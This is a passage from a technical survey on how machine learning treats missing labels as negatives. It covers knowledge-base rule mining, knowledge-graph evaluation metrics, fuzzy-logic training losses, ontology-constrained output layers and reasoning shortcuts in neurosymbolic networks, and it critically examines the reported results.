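The corrected methods keep the assumed negatives but weaken their influence. One gives them less weight, so that together they count as much as the single positive. Another, label smoothing, replaces the targets of 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme values. A third estimates the missing labels during training, guided by the average number of true labels per image. The best results on COCO and VOC also required training only the network's last layer at first, so the treatment of negatives does not explain the whole gain. On CUB, where each image has over 30 true labels, every method performed far worse than training with full labels.

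Cole and colleagues acknowledge that dropping labels at random made the problem easier than it usually is, because real annotators may overlook small objects. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Beyond the Obvious*, study the case where annotators name the most prominent object. They found on COCO that the objects these labels omit tend to look different from the labelled ones, so a handbag in the foreground is a poor guide to recognising one under a table. Their network therefore proposes one likely positive per image from the missing labels, and a second model, trained on images with captions, checks whether the class name fits the picture. A proposal that passes may still be wrong, so the method uses it only to help raise the training targets for similar cases, not as a confirmed label.

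The closed-world default, which treats all missing labels as negative, is still the common strategy according to *Adaptive Gradient Calibration for Single-Positive Multi-Label Learning* (2025), a paper on satellite and aerial images. *Hyperbolic Structured Classification for Robust Single Positive Multi-label Learning* (2025) reports that the dominant way to recover the missing labels is to have a model predict them and then train on the predictions.

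### Mining rules from incomplete records

Programs that search a knowledge base for general rules also need counterexamples. Suppose the rule "people were born in the city where they died" makes 100 predictions. The knowledge base contains 40 of them. It records a different birthplace for another 10 people and no birthplace for the remaining 50.

Standard confidence divides the confirmed predictions by all of them, which gives 40/100 = 0.40. It counts the 50 people without a recorded birthplace as evidence against the rule, so it is a closed-world measure. Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues (2013), in *AMIE*, propose a different measure based on the partial completeness assumption: if a knowledge base records at least one value of a relation for a subject, it records all of them. Only the 10 conflicting predictions then count as false, and the 50 others drop out:

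partial-completeness confidence = 40 / (40 + 10) = 0.80

This applies local closure one subject at a time and resembles Elkan and Noto's correction. Half of the predictions concern people with a recorded birthplace, and dividing 0.40 by 0.5 gives 0.80.

Everyone has exactly one birthplace, so if the records are correct, the true share of correct predictions lies between 0.40 and 0.90. Standard confidence is the lower bound, 0.40. This is misleading when birthplaces are missing for reasons unrelated to whether the rule holds. The rule is then right about as often for the 50 people without a recorded birthplace as for the other 50, so about 80% of all the predictions are correct.

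Partial-completeness confidence is misleading when subjects without a recorded value differ from those with one. For example, the reversed rule, "people die in the city where they were born", could have the same counts. The 50 people with no recorded place of death may still be alive. If so, none of the predictions about them is true, so 0.40 is correct and 0.80 is twice as high as it should be.

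Relations with several values cause the opposite error. Marie Curie's entry listed only her Polish citizenship, so a correct prediction that she was also a French citizen would count against the rule that made it. *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining* (2024) describes the assumption as the idea that facts enter a knowledge base in batches, and calls it sensible for relations with one value or nearly one, such as place of birth. Galárraga and colleagues add that it is reasonable for knowledge bases extracted from a single source, which tend to contain either all the values for a subject or none.

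The researchers tested both measures on YAGO2, a knowledge base with about 948,000 facts. They ranked the rules by each measure and checked the new predictions against a later version of YAGO and samples from Wikipedia. The top 30 rules by standard confidence made 113,000 predictions, of which 32% were correct. The top 10 by partial-completeness confidence made 135,000, of which 39% were correct. The new measure was better at finding productive rules, but most of its predictions were still wrong. Across all the rules, partial-completeness confidence differed from the actual precision by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.33 for standard confidence. Neither measure is accurate enough to use as the probability that a new fact is true.

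### Correct answers that count as errors

The closed-world assumption often also applies when researchers test a network. In knowledge-graph completion, the network ranks possible answers to a query, and the test checks where the known answers appear. The usual measure is mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by each known answer's rank. A filter removes the other recorded answers so that they don't push a known answer down, but it cannot remove true answers that nobody recorded.

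Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022), in *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, give the example of the query "What sports were included in the 1956 Summer Olympics?" The test set had two answers, swimming and sailing. The network ranked both fifth after filtering, for a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 20%. The four sports ranked above them, water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping, were also correct. When the researchers added these four and two lower-ranked sports to the answers, the MRR rose to 82%.

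Such errors can change which network scores higher. Moon, Kang and Ko (2026), in *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion*, compare a network A that ranks three known answers 1st, 2nd and 50th with a network B that ranks them 2nd, 2nd and 5th. A has the higher MRR, 0.51 against 0.40. But if a true, unrecorded answer is at the top of each of B's lists, removing those answers changes B's ranks to 1, 1 and 4 and raises its MRR to 0.75.

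Yang and colleagues also derived how the expected MRR depends on a network's actual strength. Let ℓ be the share of true answers that the network identifies, β the share of true answers missing from the test set, and N the number of true answers to a query. If facts go missing at random, then approximately:

MRR ≈ (ln ℓ + ln β + ln(N + 2) + 0.577) / (β(N + 1))

With 43 true answers and 35% of them missing, a network that identifies 70% of the answers has an expected MRR of about 0.19, and a perfect network gets only about 0.22. The score rises with the logarithm of ℓ, the network's strength, so strong networks get similar scores and chance can easily reverse their order. Telling a strength of 0.70 from one of 0.75 with a 5% risk of getting the order wrong would take at least 1,140 queries, and telling 0.70 from 0.71 would take 28,500.

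More queries do not help when networks differ in which facts they find. A network that is good at predicting the facts missing from the test set scores lower than an equally strong one that is good at predicting the recorded facts. This could happen if curators had used a similar network to fill in the graph, since the remaining gaps would be the facts that such networks tend to miss.

To check the theory on a graph with no missing facts, Yang and colleagues generated an artificial family tree with 6,004 people and 192,532 facts. They trained 18 versions of four types of network and tested each on the full set of answers and on sets with some answers removed. With a quarter of the facts missing, some networks that outscored others on the full test scored below them on the incomplete one. Measures that give less weight to the top few ranks reduced the problem. A family tree follows unusually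 strict rules, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a real graph.

These measures are still standard. *On Large-scale Evaluation of Embedding Models for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2025) criticises them for the same reason. Moon and colleagues propose a measure that lets users adjust how heavily it penalises low ranks and how much weight it gives rarely mentioned things. They report that it preserves the relative performance of networks better than existing measures do when facts are missing. *HyGRAIL* (2026), which searches knowledge graphs for scientific hypotheses, still uses unlinked pairs as negatives in its evaluation, but warns that a missing link does not make a hypothesis false.

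Another approach is to find out whether the unrecorded predictions are true. *Evaluating the Calibration of Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Trustworthy Link Prediction* (2020) asked people to label unrecorded predictions that the network made with a confidence of at least 0.80. This labelling is expensive, and it misses true facts that the network scored low. *BLADE* (2026) avoids it by removing some true links before training, then testing whether the network ranks them above negatives. That test shows whether a network can recover recorded facts, which may be easier to predict than unrecorded ones.

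An ontology can supply negatives without relying on missing facts. Random sampling does not distinguish statements that the knowledge base refutes from those it leaves unknown. *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion* builds this distinction into its tests. If a knowledge base records that Kim was born in Oslo, and a rule allows only one birthplace per person, then "Kim was born in Paris" is a safe negative as long as the record is correct. If the knowledge base has no birthplace for Kim, the same statement is unknown, and training on it as a negative may teach the network something false.

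## Networks trained on rules without negative facts

When few examples have labels, engineers can also use logical rules to train a network. A program turns each rule into a number that is high when the network's scores satisfy the rule, and training raises that number. If the knowledge base contains no negative facts, many sets of scores satisfy the same rules, and training may settle on a wrong one.

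### How a rule becomes a training loss

Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, describe a system that represents each thing as a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image. Each predicate is a network that maps those numbers to a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Fuzzy logic, which extends the usual truth tables to such degrees, combines them. If a and b are the truth values of two statements, the recommended formulas are:

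| Statement | Truth value |
|---|---|
| not a | 1 − a |
| a and b | ab |
| a or b | a + b − ab |
| if a, then b | 1 − a + ab |

A rule about all bays has a truth value v for each example. The system combines n of these values into one:

1 − ((1/n) Σᵢ (1 − vᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p)

A larger p gives more weight to the worst violations.

Suppose the warehouse has the rule "if a forklift is in a bay, a person is in it too". The network scores one photograph 0.9 for a forklift and 0.8 for a person, so the rule's value for that photograph is 1 − 0.9 + 0.72 = 0.82. It scores another photograph 0.1 for each, which gives 0.91. With p = 2, the rule's value over both photographs is about 0.86. Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise this value, along with the values of the other formulas in the knowledge base.

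Recorded facts are formulas too. If a photograph is labelled "person", the value of that fact is the network's score for a person, and if it is labelled "no person", the value is 1 minus the score. A photograph without a label adds no such formula, so the loss does not count the missing fact as true or false, though the network still scores the photograph. A network trained only on positive facts can satisfy them all by scoring everything 1, and adding if-then rules with positive conclusions does not prevent this. If there are only such rules and no facts, scoring everything 0 satisfies them equally well.

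### A taxonomy and a family tree

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2022) made an early direct comparison between Logic Tensor Networks and symbolic reasoners in *Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Under Open-World and Closed-World Assumptions*. They used two small tasks from Bianchi and Hitzler's *On the Capabilities of Logic Tensor Networks for Deductive Reasoning*.

The first task uses a taxonomy of 24 classes. The network received 22 direct subclass facts, such as "dog is a subclass of mammal", and had to find all the indirect ones. The three rules are that no class is a subclass of itself, that two classes are never subclasses of each other, and that a subclass of a subclass is also a subclass.

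| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive facts and rules | 0.436 | 1 | 0.635 |
| The same, with closed-world negatives | 1 | 0.93 | 0.968 |

(The first row's precision and recall would give an F1 of 0.607, so the published figures do not quite fit together.)

The rules alone could not prevent the false positives. Suppose we line up the 24 classes so that each comes before its true superclasses, and then call every class a subclass of all the later ones. This satisfies the three rules and the 22 facts, but it produces 276 subclass pairs, including false ones such as "cat is a subclass of dog". Negative facts rule out such solutions.

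The improvement from 0.635 to 0.968 is less impressive than it looks, because every false pair in the test was also a training example. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez derived the negatives by following every chain of subclasses and then labelling all the remaining pairs false. The perfect precision is therefore no evidence that the network can reject a pair it has not seen. The recall of 0.93 is better evidence of learning, because the indirect subclass pairs had no positive labels.

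The second task uses a family tree with 17 people, which makes 289 ordered pairs. The network received 22 parent facts and had to identify the 46 pairs in which the first person is an ancestor of the second. The researchers trained it in four rounds and changed the rules between rounds. For comparison, they used Prolog, which is closed-world, and the theorem prover Coq, which is open-world.

| Round | Coq: true | Coq: false | Coq: undecided | Network precision | Network recall | Network F1 | Prolog F1 |
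|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 17 | 250 | 0.426 | 1 | 0.597 | 0.647 |
| 2 | 22 | 17 | 250 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.631 | 0.647 |
| 3 | 22 | 33 | 234 | 0.84 | 0.913 | 0.875 | 0.647 |
| 4 | 46 | 57 | 186 | 0.84 | 0.933 | 0.884 | 1 |

The second round added a rule concluding that somebody is not a parent, and the third specified further who is not an ancestor. The fourth completed the definition of an ancestor. Most of the improvement came with the negative conclusions. Bianchi and Hitzler had reported that redundant rules, which follow from the existing ones, improve a network's reasoning. But after the first round the network already satisfied four further rules that it had not trained on, so adding them would have taught it little.

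How well the network satisfied its training rules was a poor guide to its accuracy. In the first round it satisfied them almost perfectly, yet more than half of the ancestor pairs it predicted were false. In the third round satisfaction was lower, at 0.912, but F1 was much higher.

The network initially inferred that at most about a third of the 250 undecided pairs were true, not most of them, as Wagner and d'Avila Garcez state. It found all 46 true pairs with a precision of 0.426, so it must have reported about 108 pairs as true. Coq had proved 22 of those 108, which leaves at most 86 undecided pairs.

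Even that was far too many, because only 24 of the 250 undecided pairs were true. Prolog treated all 250 as false and was right about 226, which is consistent with the base-rate objection.

The precision and recall figures imply that the network misjudged about 62, 54, 12 and 11 of the 289 pairs in the four rounds. Prolog misjudged 24 in each of the first three rounds and none in the fourth, when the rules were complete. The network made fewer errors than Prolog only in the third round, so only that round supports Wagner and d'Avila Garcez's conclusion that methods like theirs outperform logic-based ones when information is incomplete. In that round, the network found 42 of the 46 ancestor pairs, although the rules entailed only 22, but it also reported 8 false pairs.

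This comparison does not show whether leaving pairs undecided is useful. In the first round, Coq and Prolog mark the same 22 ancestor pairs as true, so they have the same precision, recall and F1. They differ only in whether the other pairs are unknown or false, which F1 does not measure. The network's training data are open-world, but it has no "unknown" answer. It scores every pair, and the test counts scores above a threshold as true and the rest as false.

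Both tasks are also tiny, and every recorded fact is correct. The researchers varied the rules and the negatives, but they never deleted a positive fact or used a perception network to supply the facts. The experiments therefore support only the narrow conclusion that a network trained on positive facts may need explicit negatives to avoid false positives.

### Satisfying a rule by denying its premise

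Training on rules can also push scores too low. He, Dai and Li (2022), in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, call the cause implication bias. Let x be the truth value of a rule's premise, y that of its conclusion and v that of the rule:

v = 1 − x + xy

The rule's truth value v has slope y − 1 with respect to the premise x, and slope x with respect to the conclusion y. Unless y is already 1, the first slope is negative, so lowering the premise makes the rule truer. This slope is steepest when the conclusion is false, even if the premise is already close to 0.

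Take the rule about forklifts and people, with two kinds of photograph:

| Photograph | Forklift, x | Person, y | Rule, v | Push down on forklift, 1 − y | Push up on person, x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forklift and person present | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Neither present | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Suppose 5 of 100 photographs are of the first kind and 95 of the second, and the loss averages the rule's values. The total downward push on the forklift score is 88, and 85.5 of that comes from photographs without a forklift. Lowering the score is correct for those 95, but the same parameters produce the scores for all the photographs, so the network may learn to stop reporting forklifts altogether.

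He and colleagues show that several other common fuzzy formulas for "if" have the same property. Using probabilities instead does not avoid this. If the premise and conclusion are independent and have probabilities x and y, the rule fails with probability x(1 − y), so it holds with probability 1 − x + xy, which is the same formula.

He et al. demonstrate the effect with four clusters of points. Each cluster has its own colour and shape, and all the blue points are circles. The training data label only the shapes, and the knowledge base contains a single rule, either "if blue, then circle" or "if circle, then blue". Before training with the rule, the network predicted the colours correctly. Afterwards, it no longer predicted blue for any point. With one of the two rules, it also got shapes wrong, although the training data included them.

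### Giving irrelevant examples less weight

The proposed correction, Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss (RILL), relies on the fact that examples with a low premise usually have a low loss. It has three versions:

- **Hinge:** ignore every example whose loss is below a threshold.
- **Squared:** square each loss, which shrinks small losses the most.
- **Combined:** square the losses below the threshold and leave the others unchanged.

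The basic loss in this work is 1 − log₂(v + 1), which is 0 for a fully satisfied rule. It is about 0.32 for the photograph with the forklift and 0.07 for the one without. Squaring a loss multiplies its gradient by twice the loss, which is 0.64 for the first photograph and 0.13 for the second. The irrelevant photograph therefore has about a fifth of its previous influence relative to the relevant one.

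With the hinge version, the rule stops pushing a low premise towards false, which is closer to leaving its truth open. However, the loss cannot distinguish an empty bay from one where the network has missed a forklift. If a real forklift scores 0.05, the rule is almost satisfied whatever the score for a person, so the correction also gives little weight to this photograph.

He and colleagues tested the correction on groups of four images that form an addition, such as 1 + 5 = 06. A complete knowledge base has 100 rules, one for each pair of digits. They removed up to 60 of them and provided a few labelled images. Accuracy tended to fall as rules were removed, but networks trained with the corrected losses stayed more accurate and more stable than those trained with the uncorrected fuzzy loss or with semantic loss, which uses the probability of satisfying the rules.

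Another test varied the number of labels on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with each class standing for a digit. With one labelled image per class, accuracy was 19% for the uncorrected loss, 68% for semantic loss and 86% for the hinge version. With eight per class, the uncorrected loss was still at 19%. He and colleagues tried several weights for semantic loss and chose the best, but report a single weight of 0.7 for both the fuzzy and the corrected losses. A smaller weight might have made the uncorrected loss less harmful.

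The gains were much smaller when the rules contained less information. In a task with 100 image classes, rules such as "if it is a shark, it is a fish" linked each class to a broader group. With ten labels per class, accuracy was 45.2% without any rules, 44.5% with the uncorrected loss and 45.6% with the best corrected one. Identifying an image as a fish does not determine which fish it is, so these rules could correct few mistakes.

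He and colleagues also tried Clark's completion, which turns "if" into "if and only if". It did not help when rules were missing, because it added false information. For example, if the rule for 3 + 4 is missing, the completed rules imply that a sum of 07 comes from some other pair of digits. A correct image of 3 + 4 = 07 then violates the knowledge base.

Logic Tensor Networks offer a different remedy when the premise is already known. A guarded rule applies only to examples that meet a stated condition, and the others have no effect on training. Badreddine and colleagues give a case with three examples, where the conclusion has the values 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8 and only the last two examples meet the condition. An ordinary "if" counts the rule as fully satisfied for the first example, so the average is 0.83, while a guard leaves that example out and the average is 0.75. The condition must be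 definitely true or false, however, so a guard cannot depend directly on an uncertain forklift score.

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez suggest adding the contrapositive of a rule, such as "if no person is in the bay, no forklift is in it", to generate negative examples. With the formula used in their experiments, the contrapositive has the value 1 − (1 − y) + (1 − y)(1 − x), which simplifies to 1 − x + xy, the value of the original rule. Adding it therefore only doubles the rule's weight. Any new information has to come from actual negative examples.

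### When denying the premise is correct

Lowering a premise's truth value is a valid inference if the conclusion is false, and it is often the right correction. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) illustrates this with the rule that all ravens are black. If a network classifies an object as a raven that is not black, either the object is black or it is not a raven. The second explanation is more likely, because non-black objects that are not ravens far outnumber ravens.

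The experiment used handwritten digits, with labels for only 1% of the images. The rules linked the digits to a second prediction, whether two images show the same digit. One rule was "if both images show a zero, they show the same digit". With the formula 1 − x + xy, 92% of the training signal from the rules lowered premises and only 8% raised conclusions. The changes to premises were correct 99% of the time, and the changes to conclusions 72% of the time. Accuracy rose from 95.2% without the rules to 96.5% with them.

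The 99% mostly reflects the base rate. Two random images both show a zero in about one of every hundred pairs, so lowering that premise regardless of the images would also be right 99% of the time. It is more informative to compare two formulas that push the conclusion in the same way. Accuracy was 96.0% with the formula that can also lower the premise, but 90.5% with the one that can't, well below the result without any rules. This makes preventing rules from lowering their premises altogether a poor remedy.

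These results are compatible with those of He and colleagues because the amount of labelled data differed. In the experiment by van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, the labelled images included every digit, which kept the network from treating a premise as false for every input. The blue points had no colour labels, so the network could stop predicting "blue" without contradicting a label. He and colleagues also expect implication bias to matter less with enough labels, a complete knowledge base and robust training.

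### Learning a digit without labels

A harder test removes all the labels for one digit, so the network has only a rule to learn it from. *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this for the digit 6, using the rule "if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6". The network can satisfy this rule by learning to recognise sixes, or by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9.

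None of the five existing methods that Li and colleagues tested recognised a single 6. Their own method rewrites the rule as "the turned image is not a 9, or the original is a 6" and gives each half a weight. The weights sum to 1, and training adjusts them to learn which half should hold for which images. They report that this method recognised 97.7% of the sixes and had an overall accuracy of 98.8%.

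Takemura and Inoue's *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) repeats the test with more systems and adds a mirrored version in which 9 is the unlabelled digit. Their method encodes the rules as a matrix. NeurASP combines a network with a solver for logic programs, and DeepStochLog uses probabilistic grammars. The table gives percentages averaged over ten runs.

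| Method | Upside-down sixes not called 9 | Sixes recognised | Nines recognised in the mirrored test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without the rule | 33.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 99.6 | 7.8 | 0.0 |
| Semantic loss | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepProbLog | 93.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NeurASP | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Method of Li and colleagues | 96.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepStochLog | 35.0 | 97.7 | 96.2 |
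| Matrix method | 77.7 | 92.3 | 65.6 |

Without the rule, the network called about two-thirds of the upside-down sixes a 9, as the rule's author would want. With the rule, five of the methods almost completely lost this ability and still recognised few or no sixes. Logic Tensor Networks also became worse at the digits that had labels, and their overall accuracy fell from 88.4% without the rule to 60.5% with it.

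The method of Li and colleagues did not repeat its earlier success. Takemura and Inoue trained on 10,000 examples for five passes, so the training set-up may explain the difference. Even so, the correction is less dependable than the original result suggested. The two successful methods also did worse on USPS, a separate collection of handwritten digits, where DeepStochLog recognised 56.6% of the sixes and the matrix method 42.4%.

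Takemura and Inoue attribute their method's success mainly to a direct match between each network output and one logical atom. This cannot be the whole explanation, because NeurASP also has such a match and recognised no sixes, while DeepStochLog, which they class with the probabilistic methods, recognised nearly all of them. Takemura and Inoue accept that how a system optimises its scores also matters.

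A second experiment reversed the results for NeurASP and DeepStochLog. The networks had to learn the digits 0 to 4 from a few labelled sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Several ways of classifying the digits fit these sums. For example, a network can classify every 2 as a 3, every 3 as a 2 and every 4 as a 3, and still get all four sums right. No method identified more than about 41% of the digits.

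Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the correct reading, because it fixes the 2, and the other sums then fix the 3 and the 4. NeurASP's accuracy rose to 97.4% and the matrix method's to 68.3%, but DeepStochLog stayed below 1% and Logic Tensor Networks stayed at 19.1%. When 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4 were also added, NeurASP and the matrix method exceeded 99%, while the other two did not improve appreciably. A network can therefore keep a wrong reading even when extra facts logically rule it out.

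## Ontologies applied to the output of perception networks

Suppose a network that processes artists' biographies scores "Dischord Records" 0.8 as an artist and 0.6 as a record label. With a threshold of 0.5, it assigns both classes, which contradicts the axiom in the ontology of Lazzari and colleagues that no artist is a record label. Working out which permitted labelling best fits the scores is more useful than discarding the prediction.

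### Adding up the consistent labellings

If we treat the two scores as independent, they give each of the four possible labellings a probability. The axiom rules out "both", so we divide the remaining three probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.

| Labelling | Scores alone | With "no artist is a label" | With "everything is an artist or a label" as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artist only | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.615 | 0.727 |
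| Label only | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.231 | 0.273 |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.154 | 0 |
| Both | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum before dividing | 1 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

The last column adds a closing axiom that there is nothing besides artists and labels. This raises "artist only" from 0.615 to 0.727 because "neither" is no longer possible. Lazzari and colleagues mention that their example texts contain only artists and labels, but their ontology has no such axiom, so a program that uses it still has to allow for "neither".

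The closing axiom matters more when the scores are low. Suppose the network scores another name 0.3 as an artist and 0.1 as a label. With disjointness alone, "neither" is the most probable labelling, at about 0.65. Adding the closing axiom rules out "neither" and gives "artist only" a probability of about 0.79. This recovers a missed fact if the name belongs to a band, but introduces an error if it belongs to a concert hall.

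ProbLog compiles each query into a circuit to avoid listing every world. Lazzari and colleagues do the same for a whole ontology, in four steps:

1. Describe a pair of things with yes-or-no variables. There is one for each class and role restriction that may apply to the first thing, the same again for the second, and one for each role that may link them. The example about artists needs 14.
2. Turn each axiom into a condition on these variables.
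3. Remove the combinations that cannot occur in any model of the ontology, and repeat until nothing more drops out.
4. Compile the rest into a circuit, with multiplication for "and" and addition for "or".

For the disjointness axiom by itself, with scores a for artist and l for label, a circuit can compute

a(1 − l) + (1 − a)(l + (1 − l))

The first term covers artists that are not labels, and the second covers everything that is not an artist. With the original scores, the sum is 0.32 + 0.2 = 0.52. It is correct because its alternatives exclude each other, so no labelling counts twice, and because the factors in each product concern different variables. Each alternative must also include every variable, so the second term contains l + (1 − l) although that always equals 1. A program can then compute the total in one pass through the circuit.

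Unlike DeepProbLog, these circuits let an unsupported atom be either true or false if the axioms permit both, but someone must still supply a number for any atom that no network has scored. Mashkova and colleagues' compiler handles the richer logic behind OWL, but it considers only the individuals named in the data, so the domain is closed while the atoms remain open.

Compiling is the most computationally demanding step. In the tests by Lazzari and colleagues, the number of conditions grew exponentially with the size of the ontology. Mashkova and colleagues tried to compile a complete ontology of pizzas. The circuit had 3,182 nodes for a pizza with one topping and 12,064 with two, and with three toppings the compiler ran out of its 22 gigabytes of memory. Writing out the conditions took less than a fifth of a second each time. Compilation was difficult because the many disjointness and "or"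 axioms link the toppings to one another. Once compiled, however, a circuit is quick to use. On a graphics processor, the circuit of Lazzari and colleagues checked large sets of facts for consistency almost a thousand times faster than two standard reasoners, HermiT and Pellet, although those programs support richer logics.

### Semantic loss and the semantic probabilistic layer

Semantic loss trains a network to put its probability on consistent labellings. If pᵢ is the score for atom i, and C is the set of labellings that satisfy the ontology, then

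semantic loss = −log Σ Πᵢ pᵢ^yᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − yᵢ)

where the sum runs over the labellings y in C, and yᵢ is 1 if the labelling makes atom i true and 0 if it makes it false. For Dischord Records, the loss is −ln 0.52, or about 0.65. Training adds this number, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the ordinary loss on labelled examples.

With disjointness alone, a network that never reports an artist or a label satisfies the ontology. A closing axiom rules this out, because the permitted labellings then have a total probability of a + l − 2al, where a is the artist score and l is the label score, and this is 0 if both scores are 0. If a starts at 0.8 and l at 0.6, training at first lowers both scores, and the gradient for l is three times as large as the gradient for a. Once l drops below 0.5, training raises a instead.

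Semantic loss is used only during training, so the finished network can still predict two disjoint classes at once. A semantic probabilistic layer prevents this by replacing the network's last layer with the circuit. The output of the remaining network sets the weights of the circuit's additions, and these weights determine how the probability is divided among the consistent labellings. For example, the circuit can give "artist only" and "label only" a probability of 0.5 each and "both" a probability of 0, which independent scores cannot do. Training raises the probability of the correct labelling, and the prediction is the most probable labelling that the ontology permits.

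The layer's output always satisfies the ontology, even where the ontology is wrong. If a musician and their record label share a name, the layer gives the correct labelling probability 0. A closing axiom would likewise rule out the correct labelling of every concert hall in the data.

### Four kinds of noise

Lazzari and colleagues compared these methods on synthetic data. They generated an ontology with ten non-overlapping classes and five roles with random restrictions on what they can link. They sampled 100 things from the circuit, which guarantees that the correct labels satisfy the ontology. Each example describes a pair of things with 25 numbers, made by adding random noise to the correct labels. The network must recover the class of each thing and the roles between the two.

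The researchers trained on 1,000 examples, tested on 500 and averaged three runs. In the table, "exact" is the percentage of examples with every label right, and "consistent" is the percentage of predictions that satisfy the ontology. The semantic loss has a weight of 0.0001, the smallest of the three they tried.

| Noise | Measure | Plain network | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Probabilistic layer |
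|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal strength everywhere | F1 | 65.1 | 44.4 | 64.8 | 66.6 |
| | exact | 13.4 | 3.0 | 13.6 | 21.9 |
| | consistent | 29.1 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 100.0 |
| Varying strength | F1 | 68.7 | 29.4 | 68.8 | 77.5 |
| | exact | 30.6 | 5.1 | 31.1 | 50.0 |
| | consistent | 30.7 | 99.8 | 97.9 | 100.0 |
| Correlated (Wishart) | F1 | 28.0 | 21.6 | 27.8 | 53.0 |
| | exact | 6.1 | 2.1 | 6.1 | 25.6 |
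| | consistent | 0.7 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Correlated (inverse Wishart) | F1 | 53.6 | 35.1 | 53.1 | 62.4 |
| | exact | 16.4 | 2.1 | 15.1 | 29.1 |
| | consistent | 13.3 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 100.0 |

The probabilistic layer had the best F1 and the most exact matches under every kind of noise. Semantic loss made nearly all predictions consistent but hardly changed how many were right. DeepProbLog's predictions were almost always consistent but were the least accurate. This low accuracy is weak evidence against its closed-world semantics, because the researchers had to translate the ontology into its rules by hand and the systems differ in several other ways.

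Some of the plain network's figures cannot be right as reported. Every correct labelling satisfies the ontology, so exact matches cannot outnumber consistent predictions, but they do in both correlated settings. It is also odd that a loss term with a weight of 0.0001 could raise consistency from 29.1% to 98.1% without changing accuracy. The researchers may have measured consistency differently for the plain network, so F1 and exact match are safer measures to compare.

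In a second test, the networks received the classes and only had to predict the roles. Between 69% and 89% of the plain network's predictions were consistent, and semantic loss made no clear difference. The layer still raised F1, by about 2 to 8 percentage points.

These tests favour hard constraints because the data never contradicts the ontology. The noise blurs the input but does not remove anything from view the way a pallet or a badly aimed camera would.

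### Recognising a vegetarian pizza

The pizza task of Mashkova and colleagues depends on closure. They used computer-generated pictures of pizzas and a small part of the ontology, with 59 atoms and at most two toppings per pizza. The training data label the toppings but not whether a pizza is vegetarian, non-vegetarian or spicy, so the network has to learn these three classes from their definitions.

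Suppose the ontology names two meat toppings, ham and salami, and the network scores them 0.1 and 0.2. If these are the only possible meats and the scores are independent, the pizza is vegetarian with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If there may be other meats, the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.72. Mashkova and colleagues therefore added the rule that a pizza is non-vegetarian if and only if one of the named toppings on it is a meat. The rule is safe for this collection because the data list every topping on every pizza, but it does not correct the network's errors when it misses a topping, such as ham hidden under cheese.

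With this rule and semantic loss, accuracy on the three unlabelled classes rose from 45% to 92%, and the share of predictions that violated the ontology fell from 89% to 6%.

The researchers also tried an "open" version, in which accuracy was 78%. They attribute the 14-point difference to closure, but their description of the experiment does not support this. By definition, a spicy pizza has a spicy topping, and a pizza with a spicy topping is spicy. Both directions of this definition hold under the open-world assumption. The closed-world assumption only adds that the spicy topping must be one of the named ones. According to the paper, the open version dropped the second direction, which an open-world reasoner would have kept. The lower accuracy therefore shows the effect of removing half of the definition. Violations fell to zero in this version only because it dropped the rule that the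 network had been violating.

### Reasoning shortcuts

A network can satisfy all the available knowledge and still get its concepts wrong. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call this a reasoning shortcut and give the example of a car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. The training data record only whether the car should stop, so a network that labels pedestrians as red lights will always give the right answer. This mistake becomes dangerous if someone adds a rule that in an emergency the car may drive on if there are no pedestrians. When a pedestrian is in the road, the network reports only a red light, so in an emergency the car drives on towards the pedestrian.

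Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, give a formal definition. Let c be the true concepts in an input and φ the program that computes the answer from them. A shortcut is a mapping α that changes the concepts but never the answer:

φ(α(c)) = φ(c) for every c that occurs in the data

Accuracy on the final answers cannot reveal a shortcut, since every answer is right. According to Marconato and colleagues, whether shortcuts are possible depends on the structure of the knowledge, the range of situations in the training data, the kinds of function the network can learn, and the loss.

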